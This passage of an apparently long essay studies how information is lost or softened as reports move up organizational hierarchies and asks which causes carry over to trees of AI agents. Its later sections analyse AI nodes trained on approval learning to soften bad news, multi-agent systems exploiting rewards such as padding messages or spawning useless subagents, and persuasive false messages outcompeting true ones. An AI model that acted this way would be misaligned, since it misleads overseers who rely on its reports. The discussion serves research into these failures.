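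Letting employees bypass their boss can also, less obviously, discourage managers from hiring capable people. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, modeled a company in which a manager recruits a worker, who may then tell the head of the company that the manager is the less capable of the two. The head wants to know this and would promote the worker. A weak manager can foresee this, so the easier it is for workers to reach the head, the more reason the manager has to hire someone unimpressive. Depending on the values assumed in the model, the company may do best with complete openness, partial openness or a strict rule that everyone reports only to their own boss.

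Friebel and Raith support the model with management writers who describe bypassed managers as resentful and suspicious, and with a 1997 survey in which only 9 percent of 305 firms had employees appraise their managers. This evidence shows that the worry is common, but not that managers hire worse people when communication is open. Friebel and Raith also mention ways to make subordinates less threatening, such as promoting good ones into other departments. A hotline that accepts only safety concerns might help too, although a report about cracked springs can still embarrass whoever approved them.

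### Rotating the people who report

The best evidence on incentives comes from a bank that regularly gave its borrowers new loan officers. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied the small and medium business division of a multinational bank in Argentina, with 100 loan officers and 1,248 client firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month, so a bad rating could suggest that the officer had recommended a bad loan. Officers were tempted to delay bad ratings, since most firms rated 2, one step below the best, did not default within the next two years.

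The bank's rules recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. The monthly chance that a client would be reassigned was below 5 percent for the first two and a half years, and rose above 15 percent in the three months before the three-year mark. A newly assigned officer had no reason to hide old problems and could gain credit for spotting them, so an officer approaching the three-year mark had to expect that someone new would soon examine the client.

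Hertzberg and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated risky firms from safe ones, after adjusting for the ratings that other banks gave the same firms in the same month. The table shows how much more likely firms rated 2 were to default within a year than firms rated 1.

| When the officer gave the rating | Difference in the chance of default |
|---|---|
| End of the first year with the client | 20 percentage points |
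| End of the second year | 0 |
| End of the third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, the bank could learn nothing from the difference between a 1 and a 2 that it couldn't learn from other banks' ratings. Officers had been giving good ratings to firms that were likely to default, and they corrected those ratings in the third year.

The bank also had a computer rate each firm from its accounts, collateral and payment history. Those ratings did not show the same pattern, which suggests that firms had not simply become easier to judge in the third year. The threat of being replaced was enough to improve officers' ratings, even when no new officer arrived. About 42 percent of the officers who reached month 34 with a client still had that client three months later, and their ratings had improved just as much beforehand.

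Officers who downgraded a client in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms, but the damage to their careers was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the bad news. New officers who downgraded a firm within six months saw no harm to their careers. Officers over about 38, whose reputations were presumably more settled, showed no clear change in their ratings as rotation approached.

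The bank's lending responded more strongly to the more informative ratings in the third year, and total lending to these clients grew by an estimated 41 percent relative to other banks. Apparently the officers had not been informally passing on the bad news they left out of the ratings.

Rotation has a drawback when the successor can't tell what the previous officer knew or did. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian state-owned bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers who borrowed from it kept no accounts, and each crop loan was due in one payment after twelve months. If a farmer failed to pay a new officer, nobody could tell whether the old officer had chosen a bad borrower or the new one had neglected the loan.

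Compared with earlier loans, the chance of default was 10 percent higher for loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term, 18 percent higher for the last three months and 22 percent higher for the last month. Loans also did worse when the officer was due to leave but stayed, which is hard to explain by a new officer's inexperience. This suggests that officers took less care in choosing borrowers. Yet as their terms ended, the same officers became less willing to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, because a successor could look up those defaults. Rotation seems to improve the work that leaves a record and to harm the rest.

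### Protecting the person who reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began running the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't punish pilots, and its staff remove names before they share a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

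The FAA gives up some punishments in exchange for information it would otherwise rarely get. Once staff have removed a pilot's name from a report, investigators can't go back to the pilot with questions. And since people choose what to report, a rise in reports about one airport may mean more danger there or just more willingness to report it. The system has collected a great many accounts of hazards, but its effect on safety is hard to isolate. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft, instruments and training also contributed, and there is no American aviation without the system to use as a comparison.

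Other organizations have tried to make people more comfortable speaking up to their own managers. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a randomized trial with more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold frequent one-to-one meetings and varied the topic. Meetings about employees' own needs increased psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished. Meetings about getting tasks done helped only in teams where psychological safety was already moderate.

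*Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, an article about an experiment with managers, reports gains in both feeling safe and speaking up. These are separate outcomes, because people can feel safe and still not report a problem. In hospitals, a systematic review of interventions to improve psychological safety and speaking up (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found 14 studies, most of which tried to educate staff.

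Educating subordinates can do little if their boss doesn't want to hear criticism. Tourish and Robson (2003), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, surveyed 146 employees of a healthcare organization and held interviews and focus groups. Informal feedback to senior managers was rare and too positive. The managers discouraged criticism but thought they received more feedback than they did, and they were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted. Managers like these have no reason to adopt any of the remedies described here.

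A direct question may be the easiest form of protection to provide. In Rosen and Tesser's experiment, almost everyone who had held back bad news told Glenn Lester once he prompted them. Asking a whole group is less reliable, as the silence at the end of the Challenger conference call showed. When a manager asks one engineer "What would you have recommended?", staying silent is more awkward than answering.

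### Changing what a report must contain

After the intelligence errors about Iraq's weapons, the US government tried to keep uncertainty from being dropped from reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgments are, and separate evidence from assumptions. A 2015 revision also defines common expressions of probability. "Likely", for example, means a chance of 55 to 80 percent.

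Such rules counter uncertainty absorption by making the sender pass on some of the weaknesses in the evidence along with the conclusion. At the elevator company, a form with spaces for the number of springs, the temperature and the number of batches would have added only a few words to the workshop manager's line. A space for dissenting opinions on Thiokol's fax would have required Kilminster either to mention the engineers' dissent or to leave it out deliberately.

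Definitions of probability terms help only if readers apply them. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading sentences from climate reports interpreted terms such as "very likely" closer to their intended meaning when the corresponding numbers appeared beside them. This is good evidence about how readers interpret such terms, but it doesn't show that intelligence estimates have become more accurate or that policymakers use them better.

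People can also fill in a form strategically. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loan decisions that depended entirely on hard information and were made by officers who earned more by lending more. The officers changed an applicant's data and re-entered it until the score passed the cutoff. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. An analyst has no cutoff to pass, but one who wants a warning noticed could still choose "likely" over "unlikely" when the evidence allows either.

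### Moving the decision instead of the report

A company can avoid some losses by letting the person who has the information decide. If elevators need up to 100 days of inspection and the director wants 10 days fewer than the chief executive, the director can credibly send only two rough messages, and the chief executive's orders are off by 14.5 days on average. If the director decides instead, the closure is at most 10 days too short. The economist Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that, in a standard version of the model, the superior does better by handing over the decision whenever the two people's interests are close enough for reports to be useful.

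If the director wants closures 40 days shorter than the chief executive does, delegating the decision would make them 32 days too short on average. The chief executive would do better to order 50 days every time, which would be off by an average of 25 days. Delegation also fails when the decision depends on something the local person doesn't know about, such as the contract for open-air railway stations.

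At the Indian bank that Skrastins and Vig studied, branches made more of the larger loans once they could approve them themselves, which supports moving decisions to lower levels. The evidence for removing levels is weaker, and daily contact between levels may matter as much as how many there are.

### What extra messages do to the reader

Most of these remedies send more messages to people who already have too many. Suppose a chief executive has time to read 20 warnings a week and receives exactly 20, which cover half of the real dangers. A new hotline raises the total to 60 warnings, which cover all of the real dangers. If the executive still reads only 20 and can't tell in advance which matter, the chance of reading about any particular danger falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

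*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) uses a formal model to show that competition between sources can overload a decision-maker and reduce what they know. A sender with something to hide may even overload the decision-maker on purpose.

An organization can make each message harder to send, for instance by requiring a written case. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* points out that this moves the work of sorting from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. But a sender can know what a message contains without knowing that it matters, as with the team leader who left out the parking garage. The added burden can also deter people from sending useful messages, as a fee did when Reitzig and Maciejovsky charged students for each idea.

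Another approach is to reward subordinates for holding back bad ideas. *The Silent Treatment* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen, 2016) models a manager who repeatedly needs an idea but has no time to evaluate the proposals before choosing one. Each subordinate knows whether their own idea is good but wants it chosen either way. If everyone always proposes something, the manager can only pick at random.

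The manager can do better by treating one subordinate as a last resort. That person always proposes an idea, but the manager uses it only if nobody else proposes one. The others propose an idea only when they have a good one. Whoever's idea most recently failed becomes the last resort. With two subordinates who each have a good idea 80 percent of the time, the manager gets a good one 96 percent of the time instead of 80.

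A subordinate with a bad idea can bluff and get chosen today, but will probably fail and then spend a while as the last resort. Whether that is enough of a deterrent depends on the subordinate's patience. de Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues (2021), in *On selecting the right agent*, proved that with two subordinates the manager can always get the best available idea if and only if

δ ≥ 1/(β + 2θ(α − β)).

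Let θ be the chance that a subordinate's idea is good, α and β the chances that a good and a bad idea succeed, and δ the value a subordinate places on being chosen next time, compared with 1 for being chosen now. If θ is 0.8, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, δ must be at least 0.79 to keep subordinates from bluffing. If θ falls to 0.5, δ would have to be above 1, so even very patient subordinates would bluff. The subordinate who is the last resort is then no worse off than the other, who also has nothing to propose half the time. Larger groups can avoid bluffing even when good ideas are rarer, but with ten subordinates, each must still have a good idea more than about 23 percent of the time.

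The model suits proposals better than warnings. Real dangers are rare, and the person who notices one often can't tell whether it is important. A manager who stopped listening to people who raised false alarms would discourage the uncertain warnings that somebody should check.

### Causal evidence and cases

Rotation has the strongest causal evidence, because the bank's three-year rule changed the officers' incentives at a predictable time and later defaults showed whether their ratings were right. There is also causal evidence that an extra level of management can harm lending decisions and that managers' meetings can make employees feel safer. The experiment on probability terms shows an effect on readers' understanding, not on decisions.

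Support for overlapping channels, bypassing managers, direct inspection and confidential incident reporting comes mainly from cases and from arguments about incentives. The argument for rewarding restraint is mathematical. The main argument for Directive 203 is that the Iraq estimate lacked what the directive now requires.

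## Which of these causes would also operate in a tree of AI answers?

The Argentine bank got better ratings from its loan officers by rotating them, because rotation changed what they stood to lose by hiding bad news. Copies of one AI system might have nothing at stake. A decomposition tree would then not need such remedies, and it might work much better than an organization if differing interests are the main reason organizations work badly. John Wentworth and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment, disagreed in 2022 about whether they are the main reason.

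### Would a shared goal be enough?

Wentworth expected HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, to fail for the same reasons as an ordinary bureaucracy. He offered this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. In his experience most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so a lack of good intentions can't explain why bureaucracies fail.

He starts from the premise that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems into parts that others can solve separately. Some problems do divide well, as assembly lines show. But a tree that relies on division has to divide every subproblem, and a single bad split can spoil the answer. If 99.9 percent of splits are good and an answer depends on 1,000 of them, the chance that they are all good is about 37 percent.

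Wentworth's experimental evidence came from Ought, a research organization that had people solve programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and handed it to the next. A participant told Wentworth that people spent their time catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted something similar, but thought people would have done better with more time each and a procedure agreed in advance. Because the relay was a chain rather than a tree, it tested people's ability to take over half-finished work more than their ability to split a question.

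The next premise is that good interfaces are scarce. Wentworth's *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* defines an interface as whatever translates between two different ways of structuring something. The essay describes a designer who asked an engineer to put something at the top of a web page and leave everything else where it was. The engineer replied that everything else would have to move down, and they argued for about 30 minutes. Neither had anything to gain from the misunderstanding. It arose because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so the same request meant different things to them.

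Finally, HCH consists of imitations of people, so Wentworth expected it to inherit both problems.

Dai replied that real organizations differ from HCH in two important ways. Their members have different interests, even if most consciously try to help, and adding members is expensive, whereas a tree can add copies cheaply. Dai argued that economic theories of how firms are organized depend on these differing interests, and that most of the inefficiencies the theories describe would disappear if everyone's interests were the same. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) had already claimed that a company whose AI workers all served its chief executive would eliminate "almost all of the internal coordination costs", meaning those that come from differences in values.

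One of Dai's examples is monopoly. Suppose only one company can repair a certain elevator, and each repair costs it $30. One customer would pay up to $100 and another up to $60, but neither will admit it. The company earns most by charging $100, so the second customer goes without a repair worth $30 more to them than it costs the company. If the company and its customers were all AI systems serving the same person, they could tell each other the true figures and both repairs would happen.

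Dai is right about this kind of loss, but the claim about economic theory is too broad. In Marschak and Radner's model, team members share a goal but still lose information because communication is costly. Differing interests alone also don't explain why hierarchies exist. In the models Mookherjee surveyed, an owner needs no managers if communication is free and contracts are complete. Dai acknowledged some uncertainty because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with perfectly matched values could still coordinate quite poorly.

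Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house whose residents trusted each other to be honest, but spent hours each week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, but would pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The charge helped because it showed them how much a risk would affect everyone else, without another meeting. These anecdotes show that honest people can have trouble coordinating, but not how much of a large organization's trouble would remain if everyone in it were honest.

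Dai thought the effort of explaining things might matter less in HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labor. More labor can help with research and checking, but it doesn't let the person at the top read more. Wentworth made the related objection that someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell whose advice about experts to trust either, so they can't delegate the problem. A defender of HCH replied that the person at the top could give the whole question to many teams and have them criticize each other. This should work when a critic can point out a mistake in a few sentences, but less well when the reader would need to know most of the subject to see who was right.

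Shah added that copies of a model should have less office politics and that a procedure needs designing only once. Training 1,296 workers in a new reporting procedure for one day each takes 1,296 working days, while a developer can give the same written instructions to every copy. Wentworth accepted this advantage, but thought that anyone relying on it should test such procedures on people first.

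Copies of the same AI can have conflicting goals. Two copies of a selfish negotiator would each want the larger share, which is why Dai's 2019 argument required the AI workers to serve one person. The members of an AI team also don't have to be copies. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models coordinate teams of AI agents, defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy whose subagents can have different roles, underlying models, tools and information. Even perfect copies know different things once they have read different documents. Shah expected that if only one of two copies of himself knew a solution, that copy would find it hard to explain to the other.

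### Messages that are good at spreading

Wentworth also argued that the answer at the top could be badly wrong even if every node (each copy that answers a question in the tree) did its best. This argument draws on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay about how incentives work on people who aren't trying to exploit them. If a website pays video creators by the view, those who naturally write slightly sensational titles will get more views and gain influence over time, so sensational titles become more common even if no creator decides to mislead anyone.

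In Wentworth's example, a node far down the tree ignores its question. It answers that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and attaches an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next node may pass the message on whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and those best at getting passed on would reach the top.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let f be the share of messages at the bottom that are false but persuasive, and suppose the rest are true but dull. If each node is r times as likely to pass on a persuasive false message as a dull true one, then after n levels the ratio of false messages to true ones is

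[f/(1 − f)] × rⁿ.

Suppose 1 percent of the messages are false, and nodes pass on 80 percent of the false ones and 50 percent of the true ones. Then r is 1.6. In the last column, every node also runs a test that catches half of the false messages and none of the true ones, which lowers r to 0.8.

| Levels | False share of what arrives | False share with a test at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.4% |
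| 10 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.01% |

Frequent tests don't have to be very good. If nodes test messages at every level, each test has to catch more than 37.5 percent of the false messages to keep their share from growing. If nodes test only at every fifth level, each test has to catch more than 90 percent. This supports another participant's reply to Wentworth that selection is dangerous mainly where nobody checks answers against the world. Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments.

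The argument also depends on messages keeping their persuasive features as they move up. A node that asked what a tunnel would cost and received an urgent message about something else might ask again. Allowing nodes to answer only with a number would leave little room for persuasion or for unexpected warnings.

Using copies of one AI model could make selection stronger. Suppose a false message has a 20 percent chance of fooling each person who reads it, independently of the others. Its chance of getting past ten people is then about one in ten million. But the copies may all have the same weakness. If a fifth of the false messages fool the model every time and the rest never do, that fifth will reach the top however many levels there are.

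Shah thought selection could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence from real organizations that it alone is enough to make teams useless. Wentworth wasn't confident that it would defeat people who were watching for it. Still, the argument shows that well-meaning nodes don't guarantee a true answer. Researchers could measure whether r is above 1 in a particular tree by inserting true and false messages at the bottom and counting how many of each reach the top.

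### How training can bring interests back

In the original version of iterated amplification, the model only learns to predict answers, so training doesn't reward it for pleasing anyone. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model gives many answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is the approval of the level above, the model learns to give answers that level approves of.

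This works well as long as the level above can recognize a correct answer. Suppose it can't, and a node has to report on the elevator company's springs. The candid answer, "three of ten cracked in the cold, and we tested only one batch", gets 6 points out of 10 because it leaves the reader with a problem. The answer "the springs are sound" gets 8, unless the level above checks it and finds the cracks, in which case it gets 0. The candid answer scores higher on average only if the level above checks more than a quarter of the answers. Otherwise training will favor softening, much as a bonus does in a company, even if the model has no career and plans no deception.

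Training can also give copies of the same model conflicting aims, like those of an employee and a boss. The model might learn to seek approval when its instructions make it a subordinate, and to seek a correct final answer when they put it in charge.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the rewards that developers use to train teams of language-model agents and lists ways agents exploit them. When a judge scores agents' messages, the agents may write longer messages to collect partial credit. When the judge comes from the same family of models as the agents, both may drift together until its scores are uninformative. A coordinator that gets a bonus for dividing work may create subagents that do nothing useful. Zhang's collection of 84 works isn't exhaustive. Researchers have reported all of these problems, but Zhang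 claims direct measurements for only a few.

A bonus can be temporary. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the coordinator of its Kimi agent swarm with the reward

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish,

where r_perf depends on how well the team did the task, r_parallel rewards real gains in speed from working in parallel, and r_finish rewards subagents for completing their work. According to the company, it reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. The bonuses encouraged the coordinator to try delegating, and their removal meant it could no longer gain by delegating for its own sake.

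Rewarding every agent only for the team's final result avoids conflicting interests, but an agent that contributes almost nothing then gets the same reward as the others, so training does little to improve it. Zhang also points out that a single message explaining why a plan won't work can save a 1,500-step task from failure. If all steps share the credit equally, that message gets no more credit than a routine one. Only one of the methods in the survey explicitly estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message.

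This partly supports Wentworth, who had told Dai that organizations are limited by the difficulty of assigning credit, even when their members share a goal. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest that Dai worried about, but it makes it harder to tell who did good work. Separate rewards make that easier but can bring the conflict back.

### Six causes and what they predict

The table lists causes of loss and distortion in organizations, with a prediction for each about a tree of AI copies. The last column describes results that would support the prediction.

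| Cause | Does it carry over? | What should reduce it | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | Yes, if a node can read less than the nodes below it have read | Longer answers, or access to the material behind them | Fewer errors with a higher length limit, especially on questions that combine details from different branches |
| Uncertainty absorption | Yes | Answers that include the evidence and its source | More overconfidence at the top with each added level |
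| Loss of soft information | Probably less than among strangers | One model throughout the tree, and complete notes | Less weight on a written judgment when a different model wrote it |
| Fear for one's career | Only through training or imitation of people | Rewards for accuracy instead of approval | More softening after training on approval |
| Rivalry between units | Only if nodes compete for rewards | A shared reward | More withholding when a node's score depends on beating others |
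| Gradual acceptance of warning signs | Only if earlier verdicts carry forward | Comparison with the original standard | More lenient verdicts on the same fault when a node sees that others accepted it |

Short messages are the easiest cause to test, because researchers can change the length limit without changing anything else. In the transit example, longer answers would make it more likely that both the August closure and the August festival reached the top. But if the limit is too generous, the top node could overlook details in the longer text. Some versions of HCH avoid this by letting a node pass on a reference to a document, which the level above can open if needed.

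Asking each node for a probability would reduce uncertainty absorption but not eliminate it. Suppose two nodes each report an 80 percent chance that a supplier is reliable, and the node above them started at 50 percent. If it treats the reports as independent evidence, it should raise its estimate to 94 percent. But if both nodes relied on the same newspaper article, it should raise its estimate only to 80 percent. The node above can tell the difference only if the answers name their sources. It is more likely to count the same evidence twice when the nodes below are copies of each other, since they may choose the same sources and misread them in the same way.

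Soft information may fare better in a tree of AI answers. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI firms will spread ideas instantly while "preserving their full fidelity and context", with every bit of tacit knowledge shared. Copies of one model do have an advantage over the staff of the Argentine bank that Liberti and Mian studied, where distant managers seemed to disregard loan officers' grades. A copy that reads "the management seems competent" would probably have used the same words for the same impression. But passing on every impression in full would again give the top of the tree more to read than it can use. Replacing the reader with a different model should reduce the influence of soft information if the problem is that strangers have different standards, but should make little difference if the problem is that soft information takes up more space than a figure.

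A model could soften bad news even if it was never rewarded for approval. Rosen and Tesser's participants delayed bad news although they had nothing to gain, and a model that learned to write from people's texts may imitate that habit. To tell imitation from reward, researchers could have the same model report the same bad news before and after training on approval. If the model softened the news before the training, that would suggest imitation. If it softened the news more afterward, that would suggest an effect of the reward, provided that an otherwise similar model trained on accuracy didn't show the same increase.

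Some of the problems that Wilensky blamed on specialization would remain without rivalry. In Bendor and Hammond's example, whether the president heard a warning depended on how the analysts were grouped, although none of them competed or lied. A tree of AI nodes with the same voting rules would give the same result, so researchers should also divide one question in several ways and check whether the answer changes.

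NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings partly because they compared each flight with earlier flights. A tree that starts afresh with every question has no earlier answers to compare with. But developers may let nodes read past reports, and in iterated amplification each new model learns from answers produced with the help of the previous one. If each round of training increased the size of the faults a model accepts by 10 percent, then after ten rounds the model would accept faults 2.6 times as large as at the start. Each comparison with the previous round would show only a small change, so developers would need to keep a fixed set of test cases from the beginning to detect the drift.

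## How much do language models lose when they pass answers up?

A decomposition tree is easier to experiment on than a company. Researchers can give the same question to one AI agent (a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search) and to a tree of copies of it. They can then read every message the copies exchanged.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described an early tree built to summarize novels. They cut each book into pieces short enough for a version of GPT-3 to read. The model summarized each piece, then summarized groups of summaries until one remained. About 5 percent of the final summaries were as good as human ones, but the model's summaries often left out important details. One version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir mentioned a woman with aggressive breast cancer but not Obama's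 election. A model that has read only one piece of a book can't easily tell which events matter to the whole. A reader could at least trace a surprising claim down the tree to the original passage.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, but developers still divide longer tasks among agents. In 2026, several researchers measured how much information is lost when they do.

### The cost of another level

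Rong He (2026) derived a formula in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* for how much of the information found by agents at the bottom of a hierarchy reaches the top. Suppose a task requires N findings, such as facts from N web pages. One agent could read all the pages, or several agents could each read some and report to an agent above them. The yield, Y, is the average number of findings that reach the final answer.

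Rong He assumes that an agent with b items to read passes on each of them with probability

r(b) = C b^(−δ).

C is the chance that an agent passes on an item when it has nothing else to read. The exponent δ (delta) measures how quickly that chance falls as the number of items grows. If δ is 0, the chance stays the same, and if δ is 1, an agent passes on the same number of items however many it receives.

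For a single agent that reads everything, b equals N, so

Y = N × C N^(−δ) = C N^(1−δ).

In a tree with k levels of agents, where each agent receives b items, there are N = b^k findings at the bottom, and each of them has to get past k agents:

Y = N × [C b^(−δ)]^k = C^k × N × (b^k)^(−δ) = C^k N^(1−δ).

In this formula, splitting a task doesn't reduce the total loss from crowding, although people often argue that it helps because each agent has less to read. Each agent does lose less to crowding, but a finding has to survive crowding at every level, and the two effects cancel exactly. The tree differs from the single agent only by an extra factor of C for each extra level.

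Instructions also have to pass down the tree. If μ (mu) is the chance that an agent correctly understands the brief from the agent above it, the yield becomes C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ). The exponent of μ is k − 1 because the top agent gets its task directly from the user.

Rong He estimated the three values from existing records of AI agents at work:

| Symbol | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.571 | How often an agent used or mentioned a search result in its next step when the search had returned only one (550 searches) |
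| δ | 0.34 | How the chance of ever using a web page fell as the agent found more pages (600 research sessions) |
| μ | 0.939 | How often agents misunderstood each other in 1,012 annotated sessions |

Two levels deliver 53.6 percent (0.571 × 0.939) of the findings that a single agent would, three levels deliver 28.7 percent, and four deliver 15.4 percent. These results are close to the calculation often credited to Downs, in which each official passes on half of what arrives.

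However, the 53.6 percent is a poor estimate of how much important information a tree loses. The measure counts pages as lost even when an agent was right to ignore them, such as a page about mattresses that turns up in a search for the strength of brake springs. It also treats all useful items alike, so it can't show whether a warning is more or less likely to get through than a routine figure.

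C also comes from agents reading search results, not reports from subordinates. Subordinates usually remove some of the irrelevant material before reporting, so the agent above may keep more of what remains. Rong He acknowledges that items the agent didn't need count against C, and that using one value for every level is a simplification. The estimate of μ depends mostly on one software framework, and the formula assumes that an agent that misunderstands its brief finds nothing useful.

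*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) made a direct comparison and found a smaller loss. It tested four models from 2025 on questions requiring several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent searched the web for all the facts, or a coordinator divided them among copies of itself, which searched and sent back only their answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

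| | Older facts | Facts from after the models' training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 77% | 75% |
| Coordinator that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Coordinator that could delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

The coordinator that had to delegate got 88 percent as many recent facts right as the single agent did, and it lost nothing on older facts. Each subordinate had a specific question whose answer was usually a single number, so the agents had little to condense or discard. The loss in a tree of agents therefore probably depends heavily on whether the agents answer narrow questions or summarize whatever they find.

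Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth rates fell from 89 percent when it worked alone to 35 percent when it had to delegate. In six of eight comparisons, a smaller model, Qwen, did better when it had to delegate.

### Protecting the agent at the top

Rong He's main argument for having levels is that they protect the top agent from errors. An agent's context is the text it can see, including everything it has read so far. When a subordinate finishes, its context disappears, along with any mistakes that weren't in its report. The top agent keeps its context for the whole task, so a false finding there can affect everything it does afterward.

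If each item that the top agent reads has a chance ε (epsilon) of being wrong, the chance that it reads no errors is

(1 − ε)^b, where b = N^(1/k).

The table applies the formulas to 100 findings, with a 2 percent chance of error for each item.

| Levels | Findings delivered | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none is wrong | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% | 1.6 |
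| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two levels maximize the last column. The best number of levels rises slowly with the size of the task, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

This calculation assumes that a report condensing ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If subordinates passed on every error they read, each report would be free of errors only 82 percent of the time and all ten only 13 percent of the time, so the second level would give no protection against errors.

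Under the formula, a subordinate with ten items passes on about 26 percent of them. If it passes on errors at the same rate, the top agent has a 59 percent chance of receiving no errors. That is better than 13 percent, but the improvement comes from dropping true findings as often as false ones. A second level is much more useful if subordinates can check what they find, so that they drop errors more often than facts.

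Cost is another reason to add levels. An agent that works for a long time keeps processing a growing context, so its costs rise faster than the number of findings. Rong He estimates that two levels deliver more than one agent for the same money once the single agent would have to handle about 400 findings. Most current tasks are smaller. In 7,244 sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, agents used a subordinate 7.8 percent of the time.

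### When honest probabilities aren't enough

Chu and Shen (2026) showed in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that even a perfectly accurate probability can leave out everything that matters, so requiring every node to report one may not be enough to counter uncertainty absorption.

In their example, a customer orders a type A or type B connector, and the warehouse delivers one of the two types. All four combinations are equally likely. One agent sees only the order, another sees only the delivery, and each reports the chance that the delivery matches the order.

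If the customer ordered A, there is an even chance that the warehouse delivered A, so the first agent reports 50 percent. It would report the same if the customer had ordered B. The second agent reports 50 percent for the same reason. The agent above them can only guess, although its subordinates together have enough information to determine the answer. If they had reported "A" and "B", it would have been clear that the connectors didn't match.

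Chu and Shen call the difference the reporting loss:

Δ = H(Y | P) − H(Y | U).

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, Y, that remains after learning either the exact probabilities, P, or all the underlying facts, U. In the connector example, the probabilities leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the whole bit is lost. By the data processing inequality, no reader higher up, however skilled, can recover it from the two reports.

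Probabilities work well when each piece of evidence supports the answer separately. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being faulty, and three agents each read an independent sensor that is right 70 percent of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three odds gives the correct combined odds of 343 to 27, or about 93 percent.

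If the agent above knows which evidence its subordinates shared, it can correct exactly for the double counting. Suppose all three have also read the same inspection, which is right 75 percent of the time and also found a fault. Each now reports odds of 7 to 1 that the machine has a fault. Multiplying these gives 343 to 1, but counts the inspection three times. The inspection's odds are 3 to 1, so the agent above should divide by 3 twice, which gives about 38 to 1. The chance that the machine is fine is therefore 2.6 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent implied by 343 to 1.

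Chu and Shen tested a harder version of the connector problem, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a final agent that received the specifications was right in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from passing up probabilities instead of specifications.

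The agents gave 44 correct answers, or 73 percent, which is barely better than they could have done by ignoring both reports. In this task, 46 of the 64 possible combinations don't match, so an agent that always answered "no" would be right 72 percent of the time.

A tree should therefore pass up facts instead of verdicts when an answer depends on how the facts combine. But someone has to recognize that dependence, and in the transit example, nothing in either node's input indicated that August was important. Letting agents share facts isn't enough either. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test of groups of AI agents in which each agent has different information. Across 15 models, the groups reached 30.1 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the information.

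### Asking before answering

A node can also leave out the relevant fact because it hasn't been told what the reader needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a manual that listed 16 or 64 error codes and whether each meant a machine needed service. Another agent had the code the machine was showing. The agents could send only 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

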